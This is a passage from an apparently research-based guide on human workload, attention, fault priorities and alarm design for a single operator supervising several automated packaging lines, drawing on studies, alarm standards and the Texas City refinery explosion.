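Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies to support the claim that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. In one of these, by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. With 16, three separate measures of performance fell significantly, and so did the operators' awareness of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent was a valid threshold for predicting the decline. Earlier, in 1978, Schmidt combined air traffic control simulations with a queueing model and found that delays rose rapidly as the time controllers were busy rose from 65 to 75 percent.

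The missile and air traffic studies gave roughly the same figure, which is encouraging. But an experiment with only three group sizes can't locate a threshold precisely, and all the participants sat at screens, without having to walk to a jammed machine and clear it by hand. The interference model doesn't show a sharp change at 70 percent either. From eight lines upwards, each further line adds roughly a minute to the mean wait, and the increments grow gradually. It therefore makes sense to treat 70 percent as a planning allowance, with the spare 30 percent covering shared stops, bad batches of cardboard and the operator's thinking time. A plant whose faults have short time budgets may need a lower ceiling, and the limit should apply to the busiest regular hour as well as to the shift average.

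The ceiling applies to all required work, so the planner has to count the glue checks as well as the calls. The rounded figures below are for the invented plant and assume 50 seconds of walking per call.

| Lines | Calls, including walking | Hourly checks | Total utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 13% | 57% |
| 5 | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| 6 | 62% | 20% | 82% |
| 8 | 77% | 27% | 104% |

One operator can't do this job on eight lines. In practice the lines would keep running and the operator would skip glue checks, since a skipped check causes no immediate trouble. Five lines keep the workload just under the 70 percent ceiling, and four leave some room. To run eight lines with one operator, the plant would have to give the checks to somebody else and also have fewer or shorter calls to get below the ceiling.

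These results depend on the call rate. Klaeger and colleagues reported that faults were less than 15 minutes apart on average across Fraunhofer's observations. If each line ran for 15 minutes on average between calls and each call still took three minutes, one operator with eight lines would be busy 93 percent of the time, not counting walking or checks, and only 58 percent of the lines would be running. Halving the call time would bring the operator's utilisation back to 66 percent, because with eight lines it depends only on the ratio of call time to running time between calls. A plant therefore has to measure both times to work out how many operators it needs.

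### Measuring workload

Refilling carton magazines for 20 minutes and tracing an intermittent fault for 20 minutes are very different work, but both add the same amount to utilisation. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, defines mental workload as the load associated with the operator's mental processes, including both thinking and emotion. Researchers usually measure it by asking the operator or by recording signals from the body.

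The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. The operator rates a period of work on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they also choose the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator chose it, from 0 to 5. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the products and dividing by 15 gives a score of up to 100. Suppose mental demand has a rating of 75 and a weight of 5, time pressure 70 and 4, effort 60 and 3, performance 50 and 2, frustration 40 and 1, and physical demand 20 and 0. The score is 975/15 = 65.

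Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*, used the index with 40 men who worked in control centres for cement production, power generation and city traffic. The average score was 52 under low workload and 63 under high workload. The team also recorded heart and brain signals for five minutes at a time. Average heart rate was 78 beats a minute under low workload and 80 under high workload, and still 80 during the recovery measurement at the end of the shift. Two common measures of heart-rate variability, the small differences in time between successive beats, did not change significantly. Brain activity did, but its average values changed only modestly. The questionnaire scores differed much more clearly between the two conditions, though the operators knew which condition they were rating.

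Pupil size is another possible measure of workload, since pupils tend to widen under mental effort. In *Determining Cognitive Workload Using Physiological Measurements* (2024), Ma, Monfared and colleagues had people assemble an engine while wearing eye-tracking glasses and a chest belt. Indices based on pupil size and heart signals rose with task complexity. However, the researchers could use data from only 17 of the 25 participants, partly because corrective lenses interfered with the eye-tracking, and a factory would need a method that also works for operators who wear glasses.

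In *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage of such signals is that they are continuous, because a sensor doesn't interrupt the work as a questionnaire does. They also warn that the value of the signals depends on how well the recording conditions match real work. On a factory floor, an operator's heart rate rises when they walk quickly to line 8, whatever they are thinking about. For staffing decisions, a plant will learn more from giving the same operators the NASA-TLX after busy and quiet hours with four, six and eight lines. The index has no set score that marks overload, so comparing scores across these conditions is more useful than looking at any one of them alone.

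### Too little work

An operator with few calls isn't necessarily a better monitor than a busy one. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness can decline when workload is low, through boredom and complacency, as well as when it is high and too many things compete for attention.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment that separated watching from intervening. Its 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting and passed any that needed help to a separate remote operator. Awareness of the situation was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants with only three tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which situations needed a person and handed over vehicles unnecessarily.

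The range of five to seven doesn't apply to packaging lines, because the participants never had to leave their screens to fix anything. But packaging operators with too little to do could easily make the same kind of needless interventions. One might reset a glue temperature that the AI controller had correctly raised for damp cardboard, and so cause the fault they were trying to prevent. Quiet jobs don't always cause problems, since people often find useful work to do. The plant can assign some of that work, such as checking samples or tracing the cause of repeated stops.

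Adding lines to keep the operator busy is a riskier remedy. If better controllers reduced the calls to one per 300 minutes of running, fan-out would rise to 101 lines. But at two minutes per line, the hourly glue checks alone would take 70 percent of the operator's time at 21 lines and all of it at 30. The need to check for silent faults would then limit the number of lines, and the stop log would not show this.

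## Dividing attention when several lines need it at once

The staffing model assumes the operator already knows about every call. That is reasonable for a stopped line, but a drifting glue temperature shows only on a screen, and the operator has to look at the right part of the screen before the cartons leave. Looking at one line also leaves seven others unwatched. Most research on how people divide their visual attention comes from studies of pilots and of students watching dials. The habits it describes probably also apply in a factory, but the measured values may differ.

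### Looks follow movement

In the 1960s the researcher John Senders proposed that people look at an instrument about as often as its movement requires. He borrowed a theorem from signal processing. To track a signal whose fastest component repeats W times a second (its bandwidth), an observer needs at least 2W samples a second.

Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark. Senders filmed their eyes and found that they looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, which is close to the theory. In later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, some of them much slower, and their looking rate rose less steeply with W, at 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, they looked at the fastest dial (W = 0.48) about every two seconds, compared with the theory's one look a second. They looked at the slowest (W =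 0.03) every five seconds, though every 17 would have been enough. One explanation is that they forgot where the slow pointers were and went back to check.

Senders had only a handful of participants. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated the six-dial version with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker, and got almost the same line. The slowest dial got more looks than the theory required, but still the fewest of the six, and the students caught only 31 percent of the crossings on it, compared with about 47 percent or more on each of the others.

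Students looked at the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the mark as when it was 45 degrees away. Senders had allowed for this in one of his models, where the next look depends on what the observer saw last time. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, a 2020 review by Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, covers that model and two others.

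That model can't explain why people also look at a pointer just as it speeds up. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people see the movement out of the corner of the eye. In half the trials, 33 students could see only the one dial of six that they were looking at. In those trials they hardly favoured the faster dials, and they caught 31 percent of all crossings, compared with 47 percent when all the dials were visible. Each trial lasted only a minute, so the students had little time to learn which dials were busy, whereas a packaging operator has months. Still, a screen that shows one line at a time, with a menu for the other seven, hides movement in much the same way.

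### Rare faults and expensive ones

Senders's dials all mattered equally, which is seldom true of production lines. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a broader account called SEEV, after its four factors of salience, effort, expectancy and value. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) summarises it. Salience is how strongly something stands out. Expectancy is how likely it is to show something new, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. Value is the importance of the task multiplied by the relevance of the information to it. These three factors encourage a person to look at something, while effort, the eye or head movement needed to look at it, discourages them.

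Expectancy and value are the only good reasons to look somewhere, but layout can easily override them. In the 2018 study, moving the fast dials from the middle of the screen to the corners cut the extra looks that a faster dial attracted by more than half. Line 8 is at a similar disadvantage because it is at the far end of the hall, and walking there takes more effort than moving the eyes.

An operator looks less often at a line that rarely fails because they don't expect anything to happen on it, and the line's value may not be enough to offset this. Researchers have disagreed about how much value affects where people look. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Fitts and colleagues took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may simply have looked at whatever moved fastest, but he couldn't check because Fitts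 had not recorded how the pointers moved. Fleetwood varied the points that people earned for catching an event, and this changed how long they looked at each dial, but each of his experiments had only five participants.

In a model by Carbonell, the operator should always look at the instrument with the highest risk. That risk is the loss from missing an event multiplied by the probability that one has occurred, and that probability grows with the time since the operator last looked.

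Suppose the operator of the invented plant has 60 looks an hour to divide among eight lines. Faults that show on the screen without raising an alarm are a tenth as common on line 7 as on each of the others. But line 7 packs for a customer who rejects whole loads, so each minute that a fault goes unnoticed there costs 20 times as much. Let f be the number of evenly spaced looks a line gets per hour, λ the frequency of these faults on that line, and c the cost of each minute a fault goes unnoticed. A fault then waits an average of 30/f minutes for the next look, so the loss is proportional to λc/f, and one more look saves an amount proportional to λc/f². The best division makes that saving equal on every line, so f should be proportional to √(λc).

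| How the operator divides 60 looks an hour | Looks at each other line | Looks at line 7 | Loss compared with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fault frequency alone | 8.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 times |
| Equally | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.02 times |
| By √(λc) | 7.1 | 10.1 | 1 |

An operator who went by frequency alone would look at the most expensive line less than once an hour. Real operators would probably do better, since Senders's students gave the slow dials more than a proportional share of their looks. Looking at every line equally often costs only 2 percent more than the ideal in this example, so a plant needn't calculate the ideal. A fixed round that includes every line is good enough, perhaps with an extra look at the expensive one.

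How operators monitor a plant during normal running may also affect how well they handle faults later. *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control* reports an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators' monitoring patterns correlated with how well they dealt with faults. However, the monitoring patterns may not have caused the difference, because the better operators may simply have been better at both monitoring and handling faults.

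A fixed round also helps with faults that nobody expects. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used 25 studies of pilots to test a version of SEEV that predicts when people miss unexpected events. They note that many aircraft accidents happened partly because someone failed to notice something inconspicuous outside the centre of vision.

### Staying with the first fault

When a fault appears on one line, operators tend to stop checking the others, a tendency usually called cognitive lockup. Moray and Rotenberg recorded the eye movements of people supervising a simulated thermal hydraulic plant with four subsystems. In one scenario a single subsystem failed, and in another a second subsystem failed before anyone could have dealt with the first fault. People turned to the second fault much later than to the first. Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to limits on how much information a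 person can process.

Limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation. In a later experiment, people supervised four independent ship systems. When an additional fault appeared, they could stabilise the affected system to gain time for diagnosis. They tended not to interrupt a diagnosis they had begun, and they largely ignored monitoring while diagnosing, although individuals differed a lot. Another experiment varied time pressure and how close people were to finishing their current task. Time pressure had no effect, but people were more likely to stay with a task they had almost finished. People doing the tasks for the second time were less likely to stay, so practice may help.

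Lockup also occurs when the automation fails. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 students monitor automated aircraft functions. They reacted more slowly to a failure that followed an earlier one. According to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, the displays resembled those of an Airbus A320 and the autopilot failed first. Jipp found that lockup was related to working memory and the ability to sustain attention, so a plant shouldn't assume that what works for its best operator will work for the others.

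People in these simulators could see the second fault from where they sat, but an operator with both hands in the cartoner on line 2 may have their back to the screen. An audible alarm doesn't always solve this problem. *Executive Control*, a chapter in Wickens and McCarley's textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines flight in the Everglades. The pilots were trying to diagnose a landing-gear problem and did not notice a clearly audible alert as the aircraft descended.

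In the ship experiment, participants tended not to stabilise the second system. An operator absorbed in a jam on line 2 may likewise fail to stop line 5 when its labels are crooked, even with a button that stops it from anywhere in the hall. Stopping line 5 automatically after three and a half minutes would avoid relying on the operator.

Finishing the first job is sometimes right, however. If the jam needs another 20 seconds and the labels can wait 70, leaving the jam would only add the work of coming back to it. But an operator who feels nearly finished may stay without checking either figure.

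### Interruptions and mix-ups

People who leave a task half done can make mistakes when they return to it. Wickens and McCarley describe a 1987 crash in Detroit that killed more than 100 people. The pilots were working through their take-off checklist when they turned to a request from air traffic control. They resumed the checklist past the point where they had left it, so they never set the flaps, which the aircraft needed to gain lift.

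A packaging operator could make the same mistake during a change of carton size. They have adjusted three of the four guides when line 6 stops. Ten minutes later they come back, see three guides in the right place, and start the line. An operator can also lose time by repeating steps they had already finished. In one experiment that Wickens and McCarley cite, interruptions often forced people to restart some tasks from the beginning.

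People resume a task faster if they left it between steps than in the middle of one. A short delay before leaving also helps, because it gives them time to memorise where they were or leave a visible mark. On the invented plant, an operator with 70 seconds to spare should use a few of them to finish tightening the guide.

Resuming a task is harder when the interrupting task resembles it. An operator with eight nearly identical lines will face this problem all day. After clearing line 6, they may return to line 4 with line 6's carton size in mind, or open line 6's settings while standing at line 4. A classic task-switching experiment by Jersild suggests why. People who alternated between adding three to numbers and subtracting three from them were slower than people who did only one of these. The delay disappeared when the two tasks used different material, such as numbers and words, so that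 each item showed which task to do. Spector and Biederman later reduced the delay in the number tasks by printing "+3" or "−3" beside each number.

These experiments measured time, so they don't show how often operators would reset the wrong machine. They do suggest a cheap precaution, which is to give each line its own large number and colour and repeat both on the machine, the screen and the written procedure. When an operator enters a command on a screen, the line number should appear beside the button that confirms it.

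### One screen for all eight lines

An overview display shows the state of every line at once, so the operator can see movement on all eight and avoid the problem of the students who could see only one dial. The lines should appear in the same order as on the floor, each with its state, any open fault, and the time left to deal with it. The 2023 dial study recommends making the critical elements of a display stand out. The unimportant ones should therefore keep still, since an animated conveyor on a healthy line would attract looks for no reason. An operator on the factory floor also needs either an overview large enough to read from most of the machines or a copy on a handheld device.

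The number of other screens an operator needs depends on what they have to compare. In a laboratory control room at the University of Oldenburg, two extensively trained students ran a simulated distillation plant for about two hours on each of two days. On the first day they could put any display on either of two screens. On the second, one screen could show only alarms or trends, so they had to page through the plant diagrams on the other. In each session the experimenter introduced a slowly blocking sieve and a pump failure.

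Product quality and quantity did not differ between the two days, and neither session ended in an emergency shutdown. During the faults, however, with a single screen for the diagrams, one operator took much longer to deal with the blocked sieve. The other was somewhat faster, but heart-rate variability indicated greater strain. Both said it was harder to tell whether the plant had returned to normal.

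Two people are too few to show how large the effect is, and heart-rate variability is an uncertain measure of workload. But practice should have made the second day easier, so the order of the sessions doesn't explain the result. A plant that tries out a new screen layout when nothing is going wrong could therefore conclude that one screen is enough. The trial has to include a fault, preferably one that requires the operator to compare readings from two places.

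### A priority rule and a marker for unfinished work

An overview shows which lines need help, but the operator still has to choose among them. Wickens and colleagues combined results from 31 experiments on how people choose between tasks. People stayed with their current task about 60 percent of the time when they could have switched, and when they switched, they preferred an easier task to a harder one 63 percent of the time. Priority seemed to influence their choices less than one would hope. In one set of experiments, people favoured a conspicuous, easy task over one they rated as more important and more interesting. Many of these experiments involved very short tasks and no real overload, so the percentages don't apply to a packaging hall. The experiments still suggest that a written priority rule won't be enough, and that the most urgent job should also look the most urgent on the screen.

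Wickens and McCarley describe a model by Freed in which urgency can be defined as the time left before the deadline minus the time the job takes. A free operator has 70 seconds to spare on the crooked labels. A leaning stack on line 3 must be fixed within 15 minutes and takes about six to reach and fix, which leaves about nine. The operator should do the labels first, even though the leaning stack is more conspicuous, because starting with the stack would lose a pallet.

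A workable rule for the invented plant would put danger to people first, then faults on running lines in order of urgency, and then stopped lines. Among stopped lines that lose equally valuable output, the shortest job should come first. Doing a one-minute job before a ten-minute job keeps the second line waiting one minute instead of ten. Refills come last, unless a magazine is about to run out and stop another line.

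Software could sort the list, but the operator should be able to overrule it, because they may know, for example, that line 3 always jams again within a minute. Research on people who control several robots found that small changes in conditions can make such calculations badly wrong, and concluded that the calculations should guide an operator's attention rather than dictate it.

Even skilled people don't re-plan well under pressure. Raby and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated landing with tasks that they must, should or could do. As the workload rose, the pilots sensibly dropped the optional tasks first, but they did not reschedule the important ones as well as they might have, probably because planning itself takes effort. The better pilots started important tasks earlier and switched between tasks more quickly. So the plant should decide in advance which tasks come first and let operators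 practise that order with two faults at once.

The operator needs a marker that stays visible for unfinished work. This could be a magnetic tag on the machine showing the line number and next step, together with a symbol on the overview that remains until the operator confirms that the job is complete. Wickens and colleagues cite an observational study of interruptions in real work, in which tasks with a visible reminder had a 28 percent advantage over tasks without one. A tag on line 4 would also show the technician, or the next shift, that the fourth guide is still loose. If a half-finished job could injure somebody or ruin a batch, a tag isn't enough, and the machine should be prevented from starting.

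### A second person

Some combinations of faults are too difficult for any rule to handle. *Cognitive Lockup*, an aviation safety page, recommends training, decision aids and a division of roles, in which the captain might hand control of the aircraft to the first officer. On a factory floor, the technician could take over the jam on line 2 while the operator returns to watching all eight lines. They have to say aloud who is doing which job, or both may end up working on the jam.

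The operator also needs permission to call for help before things go wrong. The plant can specify that operators may call when two faults are active at once and one person can't reach both in time, when a repair exceeds its time limit, or when one line is starting up while others are running. Stops overlap so often that a helper who takes 20 minutes to arrive isn't much use.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. One board operator, the person at the control room console, was running three process units, one of which was starting up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the accident.

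The night shift began filling a 170-foot distillation tower at 2:15 a.m. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09, but a second, independent alarm failed. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so it couldn't show how far the liquid had risen above that span. The day board operator arrived at 6:06, and the night board operator left 17 minutes later. Shortly before 10 the day crew resumed feeding the tower, but the outlet valve for the heavy product, which should have been open, was closed, and nothing flowed out through it until 12:59. By 1:04 the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the gauge reading had drifted down from 97 percent to 78 percent, which indicated about eight feet. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed, and at 1:20 the vapour exploded.

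BP had earlier removed a second board operator's post. According to the Board's report, running the three units in steady conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, or 88 percent utilisation. This was well above the 70 percent planning ceiling, even without a start-up. A staffing assessment had recommended an additional board operator for every start-up of this unit, but BP did not assign one. BP's guidelines also called for experienced supervisors or technical specialists at start-ups. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had analysed 15 years of operations and found incidents ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running. The one supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody with technical training replaced him. Operators had been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and the Board concluded that fatigue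 had impaired their performance.

But staffing was only one of many causes. The gauge gave a wrong reading and one alarm didn't work. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there wasn't time before the start-up. The console showed the flow into and out of the tower on different screens, so the imbalance was easy to miss. The Board also criticised the shift handover, training, procedures and years of budget cuts. The relief system released flammable liquid from an open stack, and BP had placed contractors' trailers nearby.

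The Board also considered distraction and concluded that it was not a factor, so Texas City is weak evidence that the other two units drew the operator's attention away at the critical moment. A second operator reading the same false gauge might have made the same mistake, though two people would have had more time to compare the flows. The case is better evidence about planning, because BP had staffed the console for steady running, and even steady running left little margin.

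A packaging line is far less dangerous, and its operator can stop it at any moment during a start-up. But the operator is also busiest then, setting guides, heating glue and inspecting the first cartons. At the invented plant, a planner should calculate the workload for the start-up hour separately, and either bring in a second person or leave some of the other lines stopped until the one starting up runs steadily.

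## Designing alarms for one person and several lines

A failed alarm contributed to the explosion at Texas City. Installing more alarms, a natural reaction to such an accident, adds to the operator's work because every alarm takes some time, even when it is false. An operator who has answered many false alarms also starts to doubt the next one. When one operator supervises eight lines, the alarms from all eight reach that person. After a plant has decided which faults should trigger an alarm, it still has to control how many alarms sound and how many of those are real.

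### One allowance, however many lines

Most of the limits in use come from two documents. *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of a guide from the industry association EEMUA, which engineers call EEMUA 191. *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is an American standard, ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). In 2024 ISA was still publishing technical reports to accompany the 2016 edition, though it has begun work on another revision.

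*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Safety Centre of IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, lists the limits in one table. The table combines the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 with the third edition of EEMUA 191 (2013), so a plant that must follow EEMUA 191's fourth edition should check the figures there.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
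|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | Over 2.5% |

A flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate falls below five.

These limits apply to one operator's whole area of responsibility. exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi Operator Control Room* quotes ISA-18.2's explanation that the rates depend on how long an operator needs to deal with each alarm. Adding a line brings more alarms but gives the operator no more time. A limit of one alarm in ten minutes allows 48 in an eight-hour shift, which is twelve per line with four lines and six per line with eight. A supplier could truthfully promise that its line stays within one alarm in ten minutes, but eight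 such lines could together produce eight in that time. The purchase contract should therefore state each line's share of the operator's limit.

Adding a second operator can cut each person's alarm load by less than half. In an example from exida, three operators in a control room share one horn. Each has to work out whether every new alarm is theirs, so each carries more than a third of the total load even if their areas of responsibility don't overlap. Two people supervising four lines each in the same hall would have the same problem, and exida's solution of giving each operator a different tone would suit them too.

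It is less certain how well these limits fit a packaging line. The IChemE Safety Centre bases its target of one alarm every ten minutes on the assumption that the operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, act and see the process recover. That reason is weaker on a packaging line, where the next few cartons show whether the fix worked. However, an operator there may have to walk to the machine, which a console operator doesn't have to do. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international counterpart of ISA-18.2, covers discrete processes but allows for differences in implementation. The IChemE Safety Centre says that its benchmarks are for process plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to calibrate them.

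A plant that does this must first decide what to count. The flashing light on a jammed machine counts as an alarm under the definition in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), because it signals a malfunction that requires a timely response. In the staffing model, the invented plant's eight lines produce about 2.2 calls every ten minutes, nearly all of them for stops. This already exceeds the manageable level of two, before the plant adds any new AI alarms.

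### Alarm rates in 37 control areas

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) compared 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants, with the EEMUA limits. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third averaged less than one, and roughly another quarter averaged between one and two. An earlier survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive had found about five.

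Peak alarm rates were much worse than the averages. Only two consoles never exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes, and those two may not have had a serious upset during the study. The other 35 all had ten-minute periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. A console with an acceptable average can still produce bursts of alarms that no operator could keep up with.

The averages include start-ups and upsets, which raise the alarm rate, but the companies mostly submitted data from their better consoles, which lowers it. The data are also more than 20 years old. They show that one alarm in ten minutes is achievable in normal running, but not what is typical now.

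*EEMUA 191* (Nicolson, 2014) describes a measure from the third edition that is useful for a plant's own records. The plant takes the worst ten minutes of each day and averages them over the month. This shows whether the bad periods are getting better, which an overall average would hide.

### What the simulator experiments measured

The published limits draw heavily on the experience of the companies on the committees. To test them, a consortium of plant operators and automation suppliers commissioned two experiments at Louisiana State University. Two people involved in the work describe both experiments in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

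In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) had 39 student volunteers run a simulated liquid pipeline. They faced one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes, once with the alarms listed by time and once grouped by priority. Response times were no different from one alarm to ten, but were significantly longer at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced this slowdown. At 20 alarms, the students also answered the high-priority ones sooner by neglecting the low-priority ones.

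The second experiment used professionals and longer sessions. Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes. The operators needed about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. A queue is expected at that rate, because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each make 13 minutes of work every ten minutes.

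The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. They did about as well as the students with 10 alarms in ten minutes, but were about twice as fast with 20. A plant that tests its alarms on a quiet day could therefore conclude that a new operator is as capable as an experienced one.

These rates are upper limits, because the participants only had to answer alarms. They had no magazines to refill or samples to check, and they responded at a screen without walking to a machine. In addition, four-fifths of the professionals' alarms were low priority. Chemical Processing concludes that the published limits are conservative, but that an alarm rate means little without an assumption about the operator's other work.

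A more realistic task gives a lower limit. Reising and Montgomery cite an analysis of videos of operators dealing with upsets in training simulators, where each alarm took an average of 49 seconds. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 percent of the time, that allows about one alarm a minute, which supports the limit of ten in ten minutes. The same calculation with the professionals' 26 seconds, measured on the less realistic task, would allow 18 in ten minutes.

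For the invented plant, the calculation should use the plant's own handling time. At three minutes per call, the operator can finish 3.3 calls in ten minutes without a pause, or 2.3 under the 70 percent planning ceiling, so four calls in ten minutes are too many. Under the control room definition of a flood, the plant's reports would show no flood until the eleventh alarm, long after the operator had fallen behind.

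### Reading a flood

Once an alarm flood has started, the operator needs to find its cause. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial with 45 console operators at Sasol's synthetic fuel operations in Secunda, South Africa. Each operator went through six simulated floods of eight to ten minutes, averaging 110 alarms per ten minutes. They had to identify where the problem was, which alarms mattered and what conditions had caused them.

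The operators used either the usual scrolling list or one of two new displays. One arranged the alarms by equipment area, and the other also placed them along a time axis. Operators did better when they picked one area, looked only at its alarms, dealt with those and then returned to the overview. This method helped more with the time-based display than with the scrolling list. Although every operator had two hours of training in the displays and the method, many went back to reading a single long list. Some believed they were doing better that way because they didn't know which alarms they had missed.

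The link between method and score is a correlation, so it may partly reflect that better operators chose the better method. The account also comes from people who worked on the project, and Sasol later adopted the new display. But the operators' return to old habits is more believable because the project team is unlikely to have wanted that result.

On a floor with several lines, the obvious area to select is a line. If the compressed air fails and each of the eight lines raises four alarms, the operator gets 32 within a minute or so. At 26 seconds each, they would take almost 14 minutes to work through. An overview that shows all eight lines losing air pressure at once points to the compressor straight away. Operators should practise with simulated alarm floods and then see a list of what they missed, which the training at Sasol did not provide.

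### Doubts about alarm reduction

Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, doubt that reducing the number of alarms has helped operators much. They cite a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita in which software removed 80 percent of the alarms. Operators with the reduced set took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. A 1985 study of another system that used logic to reduce alarms also found no improvement. Stanton and colleagues suggest that operators use seemingly redundant alarms to keep track of the process, and have to search for the information when those alarms are removed.

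The 1989 result is hard to interpret because the new display also introduced colour coding, but the underlying worry is plausible. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) reports that organisations struggle to reduce alarms while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing.

Stanton and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 45 people sorted messages on a scrolling list into target alarms and others while judging whether pairs of rotated figures matched. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and targets made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of them. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates. The share of targets made no significant difference.

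This is weaker evidence against removing false alarms than it may seem. Each combination of rate and share had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, participants could dismiss a non-target by reading it, whereas an operator may have to walk to line 8 and open a guard to find out that nothing is wrong. Even the slowest rate was 75 messages in ten minutes, many times what the packaging operator receives.

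The doubts are a reason to keep the information when removing the alarm. For example, if the retry count on line 4's cardboard feeder no longer sounds the horn, the count should still appear on line 4's page.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the plant extends the AI monitor to a fault that the staffing calculation left out, a carton flap folded the wrong way. It happens once per line per shift. The monitor checks each line once a minute, or 480 times a shift. It detects 95 percent of these faults and raises an alarm in 0.5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Each fault is present for only one check, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

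Each line then produces 0.95 real alarms a shift. The other 479 checks produce 479 × 0.005 = 2.4 false ones. Eight lines together give 7.6 real alarms and 19.2 false ones, about 27 in all, of which 28 percent are real. That share is the positive predictive value. In general, if p is the chance that a check finds a fault present, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

positive predictive value = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

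A monitor that is right in more than 99 percent of its checks can therefore be wrong in almost three-quarters of its alarms, because it checks far more good cartons than bad ones. If it checked every carton instead, at 20 a minute, the same false-positive rate would give 48 false alarms per line per shift. When a supplier quotes an accuracy figure, the buyer should ask how often the monitor runs a check.

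| Change to the example | Alarms a shift on eight lines | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 28% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 27 | 29% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 11 | 66% |
| Faults become ten times rarer | 20 | 4% |

Reducing false positives changes the operator's experience of the alarms far more than improving detection does, which has little effect. The last row shows that if an AI controller makes faults rare, each alarm is less likely to signal a real fault, even though the monitor is as good as before.

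The 27 alarms average 0.6 per ten minutes, comfortably within the published target. But with the 2.2 calls from the staffing model, the operator receives 2.8 in total. If calls arrive independently, about 30% of ten-minute periods will bring four or more, which is more than this operator can finish. At three minutes each, the new alarms take 80 minutes of the shift and add about 17 percentage points to utilisation.

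Eight lines were already too many for one operator once walking and glue checks were included. Again counting 50 seconds of walking per alarm, the new alarms would raise total utilisation from 70 to about 83 percent with five lines, and from 57 to about 68 percent with four. The new detector would therefore take up roughly as much of the operator's time as a fifth line.

### Crying wolf

After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. According to a description cited by Stanton and colleagues, once an alarm has proved unreliable, the operator's first guess is that the next one is false too, and each further false alarm adds to the distrust. *Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms* (Herdt, 2021) cites several studies in which frequent false alarms led people to respond less.

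Some of the most extreme false-alarm rates are in hospitals. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research that found 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms to be invalid, and other studies in which the resulting distrust measurably slowed responses to real events. Intensive care nurses may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. The invented plant has far fewer alarms and a larger share of them are real, so distrust would probably slow responses less there, but these figures don't give a safe minimum for the positive predictive value.

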